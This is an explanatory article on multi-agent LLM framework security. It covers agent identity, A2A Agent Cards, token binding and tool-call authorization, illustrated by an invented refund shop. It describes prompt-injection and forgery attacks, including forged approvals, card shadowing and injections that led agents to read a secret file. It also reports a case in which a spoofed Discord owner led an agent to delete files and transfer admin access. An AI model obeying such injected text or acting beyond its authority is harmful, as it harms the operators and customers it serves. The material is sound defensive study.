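# Security of multi-agent LLM frameworks: agent identity, access control and prompt injection

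## What is a conversational multi-agent framework, and what would it mean for one to be secure?

A conversational multi-agent framework is a software library for building programs out of several language-model agents that work by sending one another messages. An agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop. It has standing instructions, a message history and usually some tools, which are functions the model can call to search a database, send an email or run a script. The framework carries the agents' messages, chooses which agent acts next and executes their tool calls. AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph are well-known examples. Developers use them to divide a job among specialized agents, such as a researcher, a programmer and a reviewer, instead of giving one agent every instruction and tool.

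Dividing a job among agents also divides the access. One agent reads web pages or incoming mail written by strangers, while another agent two messages away may be able to run code or spend money. Security depends largely on whether a stranger's text can influence the messages between agents so that the second agent misuses that access.

An invented shop, used as the example from here on, handles refunds with three agents. The Reader opens and summarises customers' emails, the Planner decides what to do, and the Payments agent holds a refund tool, a function that sends money back to a customer. Anyone can email the shop, but outsiders should not be able to trigger a payment that it does not owe.

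### One turn of the conversation

Suppose an email arrives about order 4417. The application puts a message into the shared history, and the framework picks the Reader to go first. It assembles the Reader's input (instructions, history and descriptions of the available tools) and sends it to the model. The model produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it produces a tool call that names "open email" and gives a message number. Ordinary code, not the model, then finds the function with that name, runs it, and appends the result to the history as text. The model runs again with the email in its input and writes a summary, which the framework passes on before it picks the next agent.

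OpenAI's *Running agents*, a manual page for its Agents SDK, describes the loop roughly as follows. The runner calls the current agent's model. If the model gives a final answer, the run ends. If it calls a tool, the runner executes the tool and repeats the loop. If it hands over to another agent, the runner switches to that agent and repeats the loop. A limit on the number of turns stops a run that never finishes. AutoGen's loop, as Microsoft's *Group Chat* describes it, uses messages instead. A manager sends one agent a request to speak, and the agent publishes its reply to everyone. In Microsoft's sample code, that reply has the same message type as a human user's request, and only a source field distinguishes them.

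Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the turn of a single agent as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t), \qquad (E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad Tr_t = Tr_{t-1} \circ (a_t, obs_t).$$

Here $f$ is the language model, $p$ the user's prompt, $M_t$ the agent's memory (including standing instructions) and $Tr_{t-1}$ the trajectory (all earlier actions and their results). The model samples an action $a_t$. The outside world then moves from state $E_{t-1}$ to $E_t$ and returns an observation $obs_t$, which joins the trajectory and becomes input to every later action. The model receives prompt, trajectory and memory together in one context, although the notation separates them. The customer's email appears in that context as an observation, below the shop's own instructions, and can influence everything the Reader does next. In a group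 of agents, another agent's message arrives much like the email, as an observation.

### Who speaks next, and who hears it

Frameworks arrange turns in several patterns. The differences that matter for security are who picks the next agent and how much of the conversation that agent receives.

In the simplest pattern, agents act in a fixed order, which CrewAI's *Processes* calls sequential. In the circular form, round robin, the agents take turns in an order the developer sets when the program starts. An attacker's text cannot change that order because the program does not compute it from text, but the text can still change what each agent does on its turn.

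With a central orchestrator, a manager agent decides at each step which agent to call. According to CrewAI, the manager in its hierarchical process allocates tasks based on the agents' capabilities, reviews their results and judges whether each task is complete. The manager does more in Microsoft's "magentic" pattern. According to *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), it turns a goal into a plan, assigns the work, checks a progress ledger after each round and replans when the team stalls. The developer chooses the participants and limits the number of rounds, stalls and resets, while the manager makes all other decisions between the goal and the answer.

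That flexibility creates a security weakness, which Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* by separating data from metadata. Data is the content the agents produce, while metadata consists of operational messages such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. An orchestrator has to act on metadata to recover from a failed step, so anyone who can forge an error message can influence which agent runs next.

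Group chat puts all the agents on one thread. Microsoft describes it as a star with an orchestrator in the middle. After each turn, the orchestrator broadcasts the reply to all the other agents, so every agent has the full history. It then selects the next speaker by round robin, by asking a model, or by custom code. In the older group chat of AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, a model picks the speaker by default, but the developer can supply a table of which agents may speak after which, as AG2's *GroupChat* shows. The shop could use such a table to keep the Payments agent from speaking straight after the Reader, but the broadcast would still put the Reader's words into the Payments agent's history, whichever agent speaks in between.

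In the handoff pattern, the current agent transfers control directly to another agent, without an orchestrator between them. In the sample in OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the developer gives a triage agent a list of two tutor agents, and the model can pass a pupil's question to whichever one it chooses.

### The frameworks in 2026

AutoGen had its first public preview in September 2023, and AG2 diverged from its code in November 2024. Microsoft introduced a successor to AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. It combines AutoGen's orchestration with Microsoft's Semantic Kernel library, and Microsoft (2026) declared version 1.0 ready for production in April of that year. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, but sources differ on who maintains it. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes Microsoft as promising continued bug fixes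 and security patches, whereas the readme of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, in a copy on a personal GitHub page, describes the project as "community managed going forward." A team that still runs AutoGen may want to find out who will write future patches. AG2 also redesigned its framework for version 1.0, and the original, now called AG2 Classic, receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. The table of permitted speakers described above is part of Classic.

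Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is the same kind of library as CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes pass along a shared state. OpenClaw is a runtime with persistent workspaces, in which a gateway routes messages to agents and sessions. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, ran twelve attack experiments on LangGraph, OpenClaw, AutoGen and LangChain, a related library for single agents with tools. Triedman and colleagues attacked the frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. Neither group tested Microsoft Agent Framework. Many of the findings may well apply to it because it took over AutoGen's orchestration patterns, but this is an inference.

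### Some security vocabulary

Authentication means checking that a claimed identity is true. Authorization means deciding whether an identified party may perform a particular action on a particular resource. When an email opens with "this is the finance director", the system has to check whether she sent it and, if she did, whether she may order refunds by email. Lazer and colleagues add trust propagation, which concerns whether the authority behind a request and the origin of a piece of information remain distinguishable as they pass between components. For example, when the Payments agent receives the words "refund order 4417", the concern is whether anything still shows that they came from a stranger's email.

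Siu and colleagues express permissions as a graph $G = (S, R)$, where $S$ is the set of sources (users, tools, files, web pages, the agent itself) and an edge $(s_1, s_2)$ in $R$ means that the first source may access or influence the second. In the shop, $R$ has an edge from customer A to A's own order but not to B's. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this is ordinary access control. It is more complicated here because the agent has its own edges and uses them on other people's behalf.

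Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Triedman and colleagues, who trace the term to Hardy (1988), apply it to groups of agents, where hostile content can cause a benign agent to pass on an attacker's request as a report that other agents trust. For example, a fraudulent customer has no refund tool, but the Payments agent does. The Reader reads the customer's email and reports to the Planner, which then instructs the Payments agent, so text in the email could lead to a refund.

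Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Some researchers define the attack more broadly, as any data input that contains a prompt. Siu and colleagues object that this definition includes legitimate requests. The refund example supports their objection, since every honest customer who writes "please refund my order" has put an instruction into a data input. Under their narrower definition, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection comes from an authorized user whose prompt conflicts with higher-privilege instructions, such as the developer's.

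The narrower definition is better but much harder to check, because applying it requires knowing which input caused an action. Siu and colleagues concede that this information is not directly available and that one would have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. They therefore treat attribution as an "oracle", an ideal component that real defences can only approximate.

An enforcement point is code outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse the action. It avoids the problem by ignoring what caused the action. Its position matters as much as its rule. In one experiment, Lazer and colleagues gave agents a file list with a path crafted to lead out of the permitted directory. All four configurations blocked it. Three resolved the path and checked where it led, and OpenClaw relied on sandbox isolation. In another experiment, the agent checked a link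 that pointed to a harmless file, and the attacker redirected the link before the agent read it. All four configurations then read the private file, because the check, though correct when made, came before the redirect.

### Four places to put a rule

A rule about refunds can live in four layers, under the control of different people.

| Layer | Who controls it | One way to limit refunds there |
|---|---|---|
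| Model | The model's developer, and whoever writes the agent's instructions | The instructions forbid refunds above €100 |
| Framework | The library's maintainers | The library presents the refund tool to the Payments agent alone |
| Application code | The team that builds the system | The refund function looks up the order and rejects any amount above what the customer paid |
| Platform | Whoever runs the machines and accounts | The payment provider caps what the shop's key can send in a day |

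The platform is everything the framework runs on, including the operating system, container, network, identity provider and secret store. Its rules tend to be coarse because, for example, a payment provider has data on amounts and accounts but no record of who asked for what in the conversation. Application code can also check requests against the shop's own records.

Many frameworks let developers add security checks but do not supply the checks themselves. Microsoft Agent Framework, for instance, has middleware hooks that can intercept an agent's behaviour at every stage of execution, but a hook blocks nothing until a developer writes the code to do so. Lazer and colleagues likewise note that the four systems they compared may support tool restrictions or approvals without applying them automatically. A framework's support for approvals therefore does not protect the shop unless the application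 requires approval for actions such as refunds.

### A test that assumes the worst

One question makes it possible to compare all these arrangements: if an attacker fully controls one agent's output, what can still not happen?

"Output" means the text and tool calls that the agent's model produces. The attacker does not start with control of the host machine or with stolen keys, which Lazer and colleagues also exclude from their threat model. If the agent has a tool that runs code, however, control of its output may soon lead to control of its machine, and much then depends on the sandbox. This assumes a stronger attacker than Triedman and colleagues do, since in their model the agents are honest and the adversary controls only the content they read. The stronger assumption is useful in practice because it covers both malicious agents and honest agents under injection, and whether a framework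 is secure does not depend on how often a given injection succeeds against a given model.

If an attacker controls the Reader, which has no refund tool, the Reader cannot issue a refund itself as long as the framework runs only the tools assigned to each agent. But it can tell the Planner anything, and whether a false refund then goes through depends on the judgement of two other models. If the attacker controls the Payments agent instead, they can issue any refund that the refund function and the payment provider will accept, regardless of the instructions in any agent's prompt.

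A security property is guaranteed only if code enforces it whatever the model produces. Otherwise it is a tendency, something the model usually does or usually refuses to do. An experiment by Lazer and colleagues illustrates both. They asked agents in four systems, all running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to inspect a directory and summarise its contents, while an injected instruction called for shell commands to list the directory and then delete it. The directory survived in all four. In LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, the agent did not follow the instruction. The LangChain agent did, but an approval step that the researchers had configured stopped the commands before they reached the machine. Only LangChain's result shows a control stopping an agent that had already followed the injected instruction, although it would look like the worst of the four if judged by the agents' behaviour alone.

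Another of their experiments shows how little a tendency guarantees. The agents had to summarise a status report. They also had a tool for reading a secret file, and their instructions forbade using it needlessly. Three styles of injection failed in every framework tested, including a plain order to ignore earlier instructions and a fake system update. A fourth presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, and the agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw called the tool. AutoGen's agent did not, and none of the agents revealed the secret in the final answer. The model is small and dated, and Lazer and colleagues do not claim to know how much of the result is due to the model rather than the frameworks. A newer model might well resist all four injections, but that would only show that it resists the wordings somebody has tried.

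A deterministic rule enforced in code can still be unsafe if it relies on what an agent writes. One of Microsoft's samples for group chat ends the conversation when the latest message comes from the reviewer and contains the word "approve," so a reviewer who writes "I cannot approve this" would also end it. If the shop's application released money on a similar signal from the Planner, an attacker who controlled the Planner would only need to produce the word. The order lookup in the refund function gives more protection because it compares the request with a record that no agent writes. An attacker who controls the Payments agent could still refund genuine purchases that the shop had good reason not to refund, but could not send anyone more than they paid.

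## How does an agent know who sent it a message?

The shop's Payments agent should act on a refund decision from the Planner but ignore the same words from a customer, so the system has to establish where each message came from. If the three agents run inside one program, the framework attaches the sender's name to each message, and ordinary code can reliably check that name even though the model cannot. If the agents run on separate machines, any program that can reach the network can put any name on a message, so the system needs keys and certificates to verify senders.

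### Names inside one process

AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI normally run all of an application's agents in one process, and the developer chooses the agents' names. An AutoGen agent has an ID made up of a type and a key (such as "reader" and "default"), and the source field of a group-chat message holds the name of the agent that wrote it. A LangGraph agent is usually a node in the graph and has the node's name. LangGraph's thread IDs identify saved conversations, and all the agents in a conversation share the same thread ID. CrewAI agents have a role in plain words, such as "refund clerk", and pass each other the results of tasks, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). Lazer and colleagues warn that such identifiers do not necessarily establish an authenticated identity.

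Within one process, code can still rely on source fields. In an AutoGen group chat, the framework's code puts the Reader's text into the body of a message and fills in the source field with the name of the agent it has just run. Even an attacker who controls everything the Reader's model writes cannot produce a message whose source field is "Planner". The shop's code can therefore use the source field to confirm that the Planner wrote a message before releasing a refund.

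That answer is only as reliable as the code around the model. In Microsoft's *autogen_ext.runtimes.grpc*, the reference for one of AutoGen's runtimes, the sender's ID is an optional argument that the caller supplies with each message, and Microsoft documents no check on it. If an agent has a tool that runs model-written code inside the same process, that code could send messages under any name. In LangGraph, each node's code determines what goes into the shared state, so the reliability of a sender's name there depends on how the developer wrote that code.

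Identifying the sender is harder for the model than for the code, because the model receives the whole history as one sequence of text. The sender's name may go in front of the message or into a separate field that the model provider formats, but either way it reaches the model as a few more words in that sequence. Suppose the Payments agent's history contains a line marked as the Planner's that approves €40 for order 4417. If the Reader has quoted a customer's email in full, that email could contain a line in the same format that approves €400. Code can use the source field to tell the Planner's message from the Reader's, but the model receives two lines that both look like the Planner's and has to infer from context that one is quoted. A good model will often do this correctly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

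According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often identify a message's sender by conversational context and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can imitate. Older distributed systems establish identity through cryptography instead.

A correct label can also mislead, because it identifies only the last writer. The Reader's summary of a customer's email bears the Reader's name, and the frameworks leave it to the agents to notice that the content came from the customer. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, AutoGen's design assumes that agents interpret natural language correctly, and CrewAI's design assumes that a task description accurately represents the scope of the subtask.

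*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case that shows the difference between a name and an identifier. An attacker on the chat service Discord adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent already knew its owner, it compared the account's user ID with the owner's and detected the fraud. In a separate channel, it accepted the display name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and transfer administrator access. Discord supplies the user ID, but the agent decided whether to check it, whereas a check in code would have run in every channel.

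### A forged approval in four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues tested this kind of forgery in the last of their twelve experiments. They ran all twelve on LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, with gpt-4o-mini as the model. Two experiments concern prompt injection, three access to files, three the execution of commands, two the planting of false information in an agent's memory, and two trust between agents. The researchers kept the attacker's goals, the inputs and the criteria for success the same wherever the frameworks allowed it, but each framework used its own tool interface, routing and handling of state. All the configurations also completed harmless versions of the tasks, which matters because a system that refuses everything would look secure. An attack counted as a success only if the unauthorized effect that defined the experiment occurred, so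 an agent that proposed a forbidden command without running it did not count.

Lazer and colleagues acknowledge that twelve experiments cannot represent all attacks and that other models or production set-ups may behave differently. They also note that the protected configurations include the test application's own checks, so a blocked attack does not show that the framework would have blocked it alone. They did not comprehensively evaluate credentials, corporate identity systems or external policy engines, and their evidence on identity comes mainly from experiment twelve.

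In that experiment, an executor agent had a tool that created a marker file, a harmless stand-in for a privileged action, and was supposed to use it only after a reviewer approved. The attacker's message, which arrived explicitly as untrusted input, contained an invented approval from the reviewer, a request number, an authorization level and an instruction to skip verification. In the unprotected configuration, the executor relied on what the text claimed, and in all four frameworks it accepted the forged approval and created the file.

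The protected configuration added two steps. A dedicated reviewer evaluated each request and generated a structured record containing the approved action, output filename, request number and verification data. A coordinator then checked those fields before the executor could act. The forged approval failed in all four frameworks, and requests the reviewer had approved still went through. LangChain enforced these checks with application-defined middleware, LangGraph with fixed routing, AutoGen with a supervising agent, and OpenClaw with a combination of configured authorization and runtime restrictions.

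Lazer and colleagues report one outcome per configuration and no success rate over repeated trials, so the experiment shows that the forgery can work in each framework, but not how often. The repair, as described, involves no keys or signatures. It moves the approval out of the conversation and into a record that one step of the program creates and another step checks. The shop could do the same by having the refund function look up an approval in a table that only the approval step can write to. However, if a model makes the approval decision, a persuasive email could still lead it to approve the wrong refund, and the check would pass because the record would be genuine.

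### AutoGen across several machines

The source field doesn't reliably identify the sender when messages arrive over a network, because the receiving program did not run the agent that claims to have sent them. AutoGen has a distributed runtime for messages sent this way. Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* explains that a central host service keeps connections to workers, the processes that run the agents. Each worker registers the agents it supports with the host, which uses this information to deliver messages.

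Nothing in Microsoft's documentation suggests that the host checks who a worker is. In the sample code, a worker connects by giving only the host's address. The connection uses gRPC, a networking library. According to gRPC's *Authentication*, the library supports encrypted connections through TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, and lets a program supply credentials when it opens a channel or makes a call. But AutoGen's reference lists only an address, tracing, a message format and extra gRPC options as settings for the host and worker, with no setting for a certificate, password or other credentials.

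The sample listens on "localhost", an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, so it is safe enough in that respect. A shop that opened the port to a wider network would have to assume that any program on that network could connect, announce itself as the Payments agent or send messages in the Planner's name. The shop would need a private network, or proxies that check certificates on both sides. Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* notebook for version 0.7.1 still carried a warning that the runtime is experimental. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, so a more finished version seems unlikely.

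### Agent Cards and the A2A protocol

Agents that belong to different organizations often cannot share a framework. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for such agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A client agent sends a task over the web to a remote agent and receives the result, without seeing how the remote agent works. Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents.

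The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate to it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen fields in the version 1.0 card, eight of them required. The required fields cover the agent's name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, skills, and input and output formats. The fields for authentication schemes, security requirements and signatures are optional, so a card can meet the specification with no signature and no way for callers to prove who they are.

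A card may declare several kinds of credential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists API keys, bearer tokens such as those of OAuth 2.0 (the web's usual standard for access tokens), OpenID Connect for logins that cross organizations, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, a guide to an early version, specifies that payloads carry no identity information and that credentials go into HTTP headers, which the server must check on every request against the requirements in its card. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) finds the same arrangement in version 1.0.0. This is an improvement on a label in a conversation, because ordinary code writes and reads the headers and a sentence in an email cannot become a header.

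Once a server has established a client's identity, version 1.0 of A2A requires it to check authorization for every operation on a task, but AGNTCY notes that the protocol leaves the rules to each implementation. A2A also groups related tasks under a context ID, and Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification does not assign that ID an owner, so a properly authenticated client could add a task to another client's context. They used language models to turn the specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that were possible even when every party followed all the rules, including optional safeguards. They report eleven vulnerabilities and a precision of 73.3% against expert review, meaning the experts rejected about a quarter of what the method flagged. The maintainers have responded to the two most severe findings. Until the specification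 changes, a server can close the gap in context ownership by recording who opened each context.

A2A authenticates one hop at a time. If the shop's Planner asks a courier's agent for a delivery record, and the courier's agent asks a warehouse agent, the warehouse agent learns that the courier's agent is calling, but A2A gives it no way to verify that the shop began the chain. Lotfi and colleagues show that a dishonest agent in the middle could exploit this to collect credentials. Passing the original sender's identity along the chain requires a separate mechanism, such as token exchange.

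Getting a credential from another organization can be laborious. According to AGNTCY, somebody has to register each agent with each partner's authorization server and exchange a secret. A draft internet standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, would let an agent use a web address as its ID. The partner's server would fetch the agent's details and public key from that address, so the agent's identity would depend on control of the web domain.

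### What a signed card proves

The client, for its part, needs to know that the card is genuine. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address to which clients send their tasks. An optional signature guards against this:

1. The publisher puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that identical content always produces identical bytes.
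2. It signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature, together with an identifier for the key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same canonical form, looks up the publisher's public key and checks the signature. A changed address, or any other change to the content, makes the check fail.

HTTPS protects the card on its way from the publisher's server to the client. But a signature stays with the card, as AG2's *Card Signing* points out, so it remains valid after the card has passed through a registry or a cache. AG2 supports signing and verification, but both are off by default and require an additional software package.

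*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the specification as it stood in November 2026, reports that an unsigned card conforms and that the specification recommends verifying signatures when they are present. A forger can therefore avoid the check by deleting the signature and presenting the card as unsigned. AG2 prevents this once a developer configures a verifier, because the client then rejects any unsigned card, including cards from a registry or a local cache.

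The client must also be careful about where it gets the key. A card can include a web address for the public key, so a forger can put their own address there, sign with their own key and pass the check. To prevent this, the client needs a list of keys or publishers that it already trusts. Ghumare therefore separates the card's integrity, which the signature verifies, from the decision whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. AGNTCY's more elaborate Agent Badge is a signed credential that contains the card and identifies its issuer, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust that issuer.

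A correctly signed card can still be deceptive. Its description and list of skills are free text, which the client's model reads when choosing an agent for a job. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe cards that exaggerate an agent's accuracy, advertise skills it does not have or contain instructions to the model that reads them. They built a filter to catch such cards and tested it on real cards into which they had inserted attacks. With the best language model as judge, it caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of synthetic cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, so the protection depends heavily on the model used. A probe of 36.1 million internet domains found only 310 real cards, though it could not have found cards that companies keep on internal networks.

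### Making a stolen token useless

Most of the credentials that an Agent Card can require are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. If the Planner's token for the Payments service ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can send requests as the Planner until the token expires. The remedy is to tie the token to a private key that never leaves the Planner's machine and make the sender prove with every connection or request that it holds the key.

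Mutual TLS identifies the agent at the other end of a connection. On an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name. With mutual TLS, the Payments server also requests a certificate from the Planner. The Planner sends it and signs a record of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The server checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and that the signature matches the certificate's public key. Each opening exchange contains fresh random numbers, so an attacker who records the signature can't reuse it on another connection.

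The service that issues the token binds it to the certificate by putting a hash (a short fingerprint) of the certificate inside the token. The Payments server compares this hash with the hash of the certificate used on the current connection and refuses the token if they differ. A thief who has only the token can't use it, because opening a connection with the Planner's certificate requires the Planner's private key.

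Someone still has to give the Planner a certificate, and a long-lived secret in a configuration file would bring back the original problem. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator first registers a rule, for example that the program in a certain container is the shop's Planner. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it runs on. When the Planner starts, it requests an identity from the helper without a password. The helper uses the operating system to identify the program making the request, checks it against the rules and issues a short-lived certificate with the Planner's SPIFFE ID. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires. Managed identity services for agents from some cloud providers serve a similar purpose.

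SPIFFE identifies programs, so agents that a framework runs in one process share a certificate. If Reader, Planner and Payments are three Python objects in the same program, other machines can't use that certificate to tell them apart. Each agent needs its own process to have its own identity.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, achieves the binding inside each web request, which helps where proxies interrupt the TLS connection. The Planner's software creates a key pair, and the token issuer puts a hash of the public key into the token. With every request, the software then sends the token and a small signed proof. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. If $T$ is the token, $c$ the key hash inside it, $pk$ the public key, $m$ the proof and $\sigma$ its signature, the server accepts the sender only when

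$$H(pk) = c, \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1, \qquad m \text{ is recent and matches both } T \text{ and this request.}$$

A thief who has only the token cannot sign a new proof. If the thief has also recorded an old proof, they can reuse it only for a short time and only for the same method and address. A server that stores the unique numbers from earlier proofs will reject the reused one.

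| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Token bound by mutual TLS | Token bound by DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The token and a recorded request | Works | Fails | Works briefly for the same method and address, unless the server remembers used proofs |
| The token and the private key | Works | Works | Works |
| Control of what the agent's model writes | The agent sends the request itself | The agent sends the request itself | The agent sends the request itself |

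The frameworks do not bind tokens in this way by default. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran LangGraph 1.2.10 with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and found that none of them binds credentials to a sender. They also wrote a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and ties each token to a SPIFFE-style identity. The broker refused a stolen token that came from a different program, but the request succeeded when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Their design assumes that an attacker cannot do this, which is fair, since no binding protects a token once the key is stolen. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product of this kind, and they have not released the broker, but the result is what one would expect from the mechanism.

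Some designs attach a signature to each message. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) describes software that puts each message envelope into canonical form and signs it with Ed25519, a common signature scheme. Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a connection only while the connection is open, but a recipient can verify a signed message a month later, even if it has waited in a queue and passed through several servers. If an organization's gateway holds the signing key, as in the A2A arrangement that *Agent Transfer Protocol* uses for comparison, the recipient learns which organization sent a message but must trust the organization to say which agent wrote it.

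### The Reader with a valid key

Suppose Reader, Planner and Payments run on separate machines with their own SPIFFE identities, use mutual TLS and bound tokens, and sign every message. A customer who is owed no refund then sends an email that causes the Reader's model to report that order 4417 arrived broken and that the shop has already agreed to pay.

The Reader's model writes this report. Ordinary code on the Reader's machine signs it with the Reader's private key, as it signs every report, and sends it to the Planner. The Planner's machine checks the certificate, the token and the signature, and all three are valid. Nobody stole a key or replayed a token, and the message did come from the Reader. The last row of the table describes this case. DPoP's check does not cover the body of the message, and a signature over the body would only prove that nobody altered the attacker's words after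 the Reader wrote them.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are dishonest from the start. Authentication helps against an impostor who interferes with the connection, but not against an agent that exaggerates its abilities under a legitimate identity. The hijacked Reader is a harder case in one way, because its operator is honest and its record before that email may be clean.

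Cryptography could even make matters slightly worse if the developer tells the Planner's model to trust messages with a valid signature. It is more sensible to use the Reader's identity as a reason for distrust. Since the Planner's code can verify that a message came from the Reader, it can treat everything in the message as a stranger's claim and compare it with the order records before any money moves.

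Authentication still stops an outsider who reaches the Planner's port from sending it a false report directly. The attacker has to deceive the Reader first, through an inbox where the shop can filter and record what arrives. The Payments server can also refuse every caller except the Planner, so that a hijacked Reader cannot ask it for money directly. This authorization rule depends on authentication, because otherwise any caller could claim to be the Planner.

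If the shop keeps the signed messages, an investigator can also show later that the false report came from the Reader and not from another agent. The investigator needs the logs from every hop, because the request that reached the Payments agent has the Planner's signature, and the customer's email appears only in the Reader's records.

The shop can then revoke the Reader's access without stopping the other agents. Once the shop deletes the Reader's registration, the helper stops issuing it certificates, and the current one soon expires. If the other agents' machines keep a list of blocked identities, they refuse the current certificate immediately. This would fully solve the problem of a stolen key, but it only delays the problem of a hijacked model, because a new Reader with a new key will read the same email in the same inbox.

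## Which tool calls will a framework refuse by default?

A hijacked Reader can send the Planner a false report under its own name, but no money moves until the framework runs a tool call. By default, LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex (another library for building agents) reject calls to tools the agent does not have, and calls with malformed arguments usually fail. They run everything else, including a refund to a fraudster's account, as long as the amount is a number and the account is text.

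The frameworks provide capability gating, which limits the tools an agent gets. They leave developers to implement per-call authorization, which checks each call, with its actual argument values, against a policy before it runs.

### From the model's output to the refund function

Suppose the shop owes €40 for order 4417, payable to the account that paid for it. A customer's email has misled the Payments agent's model, which now produces a call to the refund tool for €400 and names a fraudster's account. The part of the framework that turns such a call into an action is the dispatcher. LlamaIndex's *Agent Classes* reproduces the source code of its dispatcher, which works as follows:

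1. It looks up which agent is active and collects that agent's tools.
2. It searches them for the name the model wrote. If no tool has that name, it sends the model an error message asking it to select an available tool.
3. If a tool does have that name, it runs the tool with the arguments as the model wrote them.
4. If the tool raises an error, it gives the model the text of the error as the result.

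The first two steps keep the Reader from issuing a refund. The limit is looser for an agent with a tool retriever, a component that searches a large collection for relevant tools. The dispatcher repeats that search using the tool name the model wrote, so the model may be able to call a tool that never appeared in its input.

These steps do not compare the arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types. A missing argument still causes an error, because Python cannot run the function without it. But if the model passes text in place of a number, the text still reaches the tool, which may or may not fail on it. At the last step, if the refund function sends the money and then fails while writing the receipt, the model receives an error and may well call the function again.

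LangGraph also looks the tool up by name, but it is stricter about types and usually checks the arguments against the schema before running the tool. According to LangChain's *ToolNode*, invalid arguments produce a descriptive error message for the model by default, while errors from inside the tool go to the program.

The €400 call passes all these checks. The Payments agent has a refund tool, 400 is a valid amount, and the fraudster's account number is in the right format. A developer can add rules about values to a schema, and an example in LangChain's documentation accepts only the number 37. But no framework can supply the rule that a refund for order 4417 must go to the account that paid for the order.

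A developer can also keep the model from setting the account. LangChain's *tool node* reference describes arguments that the framework fills in from the program's state and hides from the model. If the shop's code stores the paying account in that state, the model can request a refund but can't choose where the money goes.

### The June 2026 audit

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of three toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of them has a deterministic check on argument values that runs before the tool does and fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call if anything goes wrong. The paper names the exact versions of the public source code, so others can repeat the audit.

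The gap matters most in Stripe's toolkit because its tools move money. A developer can limit which kinds of action the toolkit offers, and can use a restricted key to limit what it can do in the Stripe account. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplied. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may have its own checks, but the audit did not cover its code.

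The frameworks' documented design makes the developer responsible for these checks, so Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a formal software vulnerability. The gap becomes dangerous only when a developer exposes a tool with side effects and trusts the arguments the model supplies. The audit also identifies a smaller problem, which is that when a model requests a tool it does not have, LlamaIndex treats the request as a mistake for the model to correct and not as a security event. But if the Reader suddenly asks for the refund tool, an injection is one of the likeliest explanations, so the shop would do well to log such requests.

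LangChain's callbacks are functions that the framework runs at set moments, such as just before a tool starts. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists this pre-tool callback among hooks that can enforce a policy in production, but Mellafe Zuvic's audit treats callbacks as a way to observe calls, because a callback's return value does not reliably stop one. A developer who uses a callback to enforce a policy should test that the tool does not run after a refusal. LangGraph's optional wrapper for tool calls seems a better place for the check because it surrounds the tool's execution, but no wrapper is present by default.

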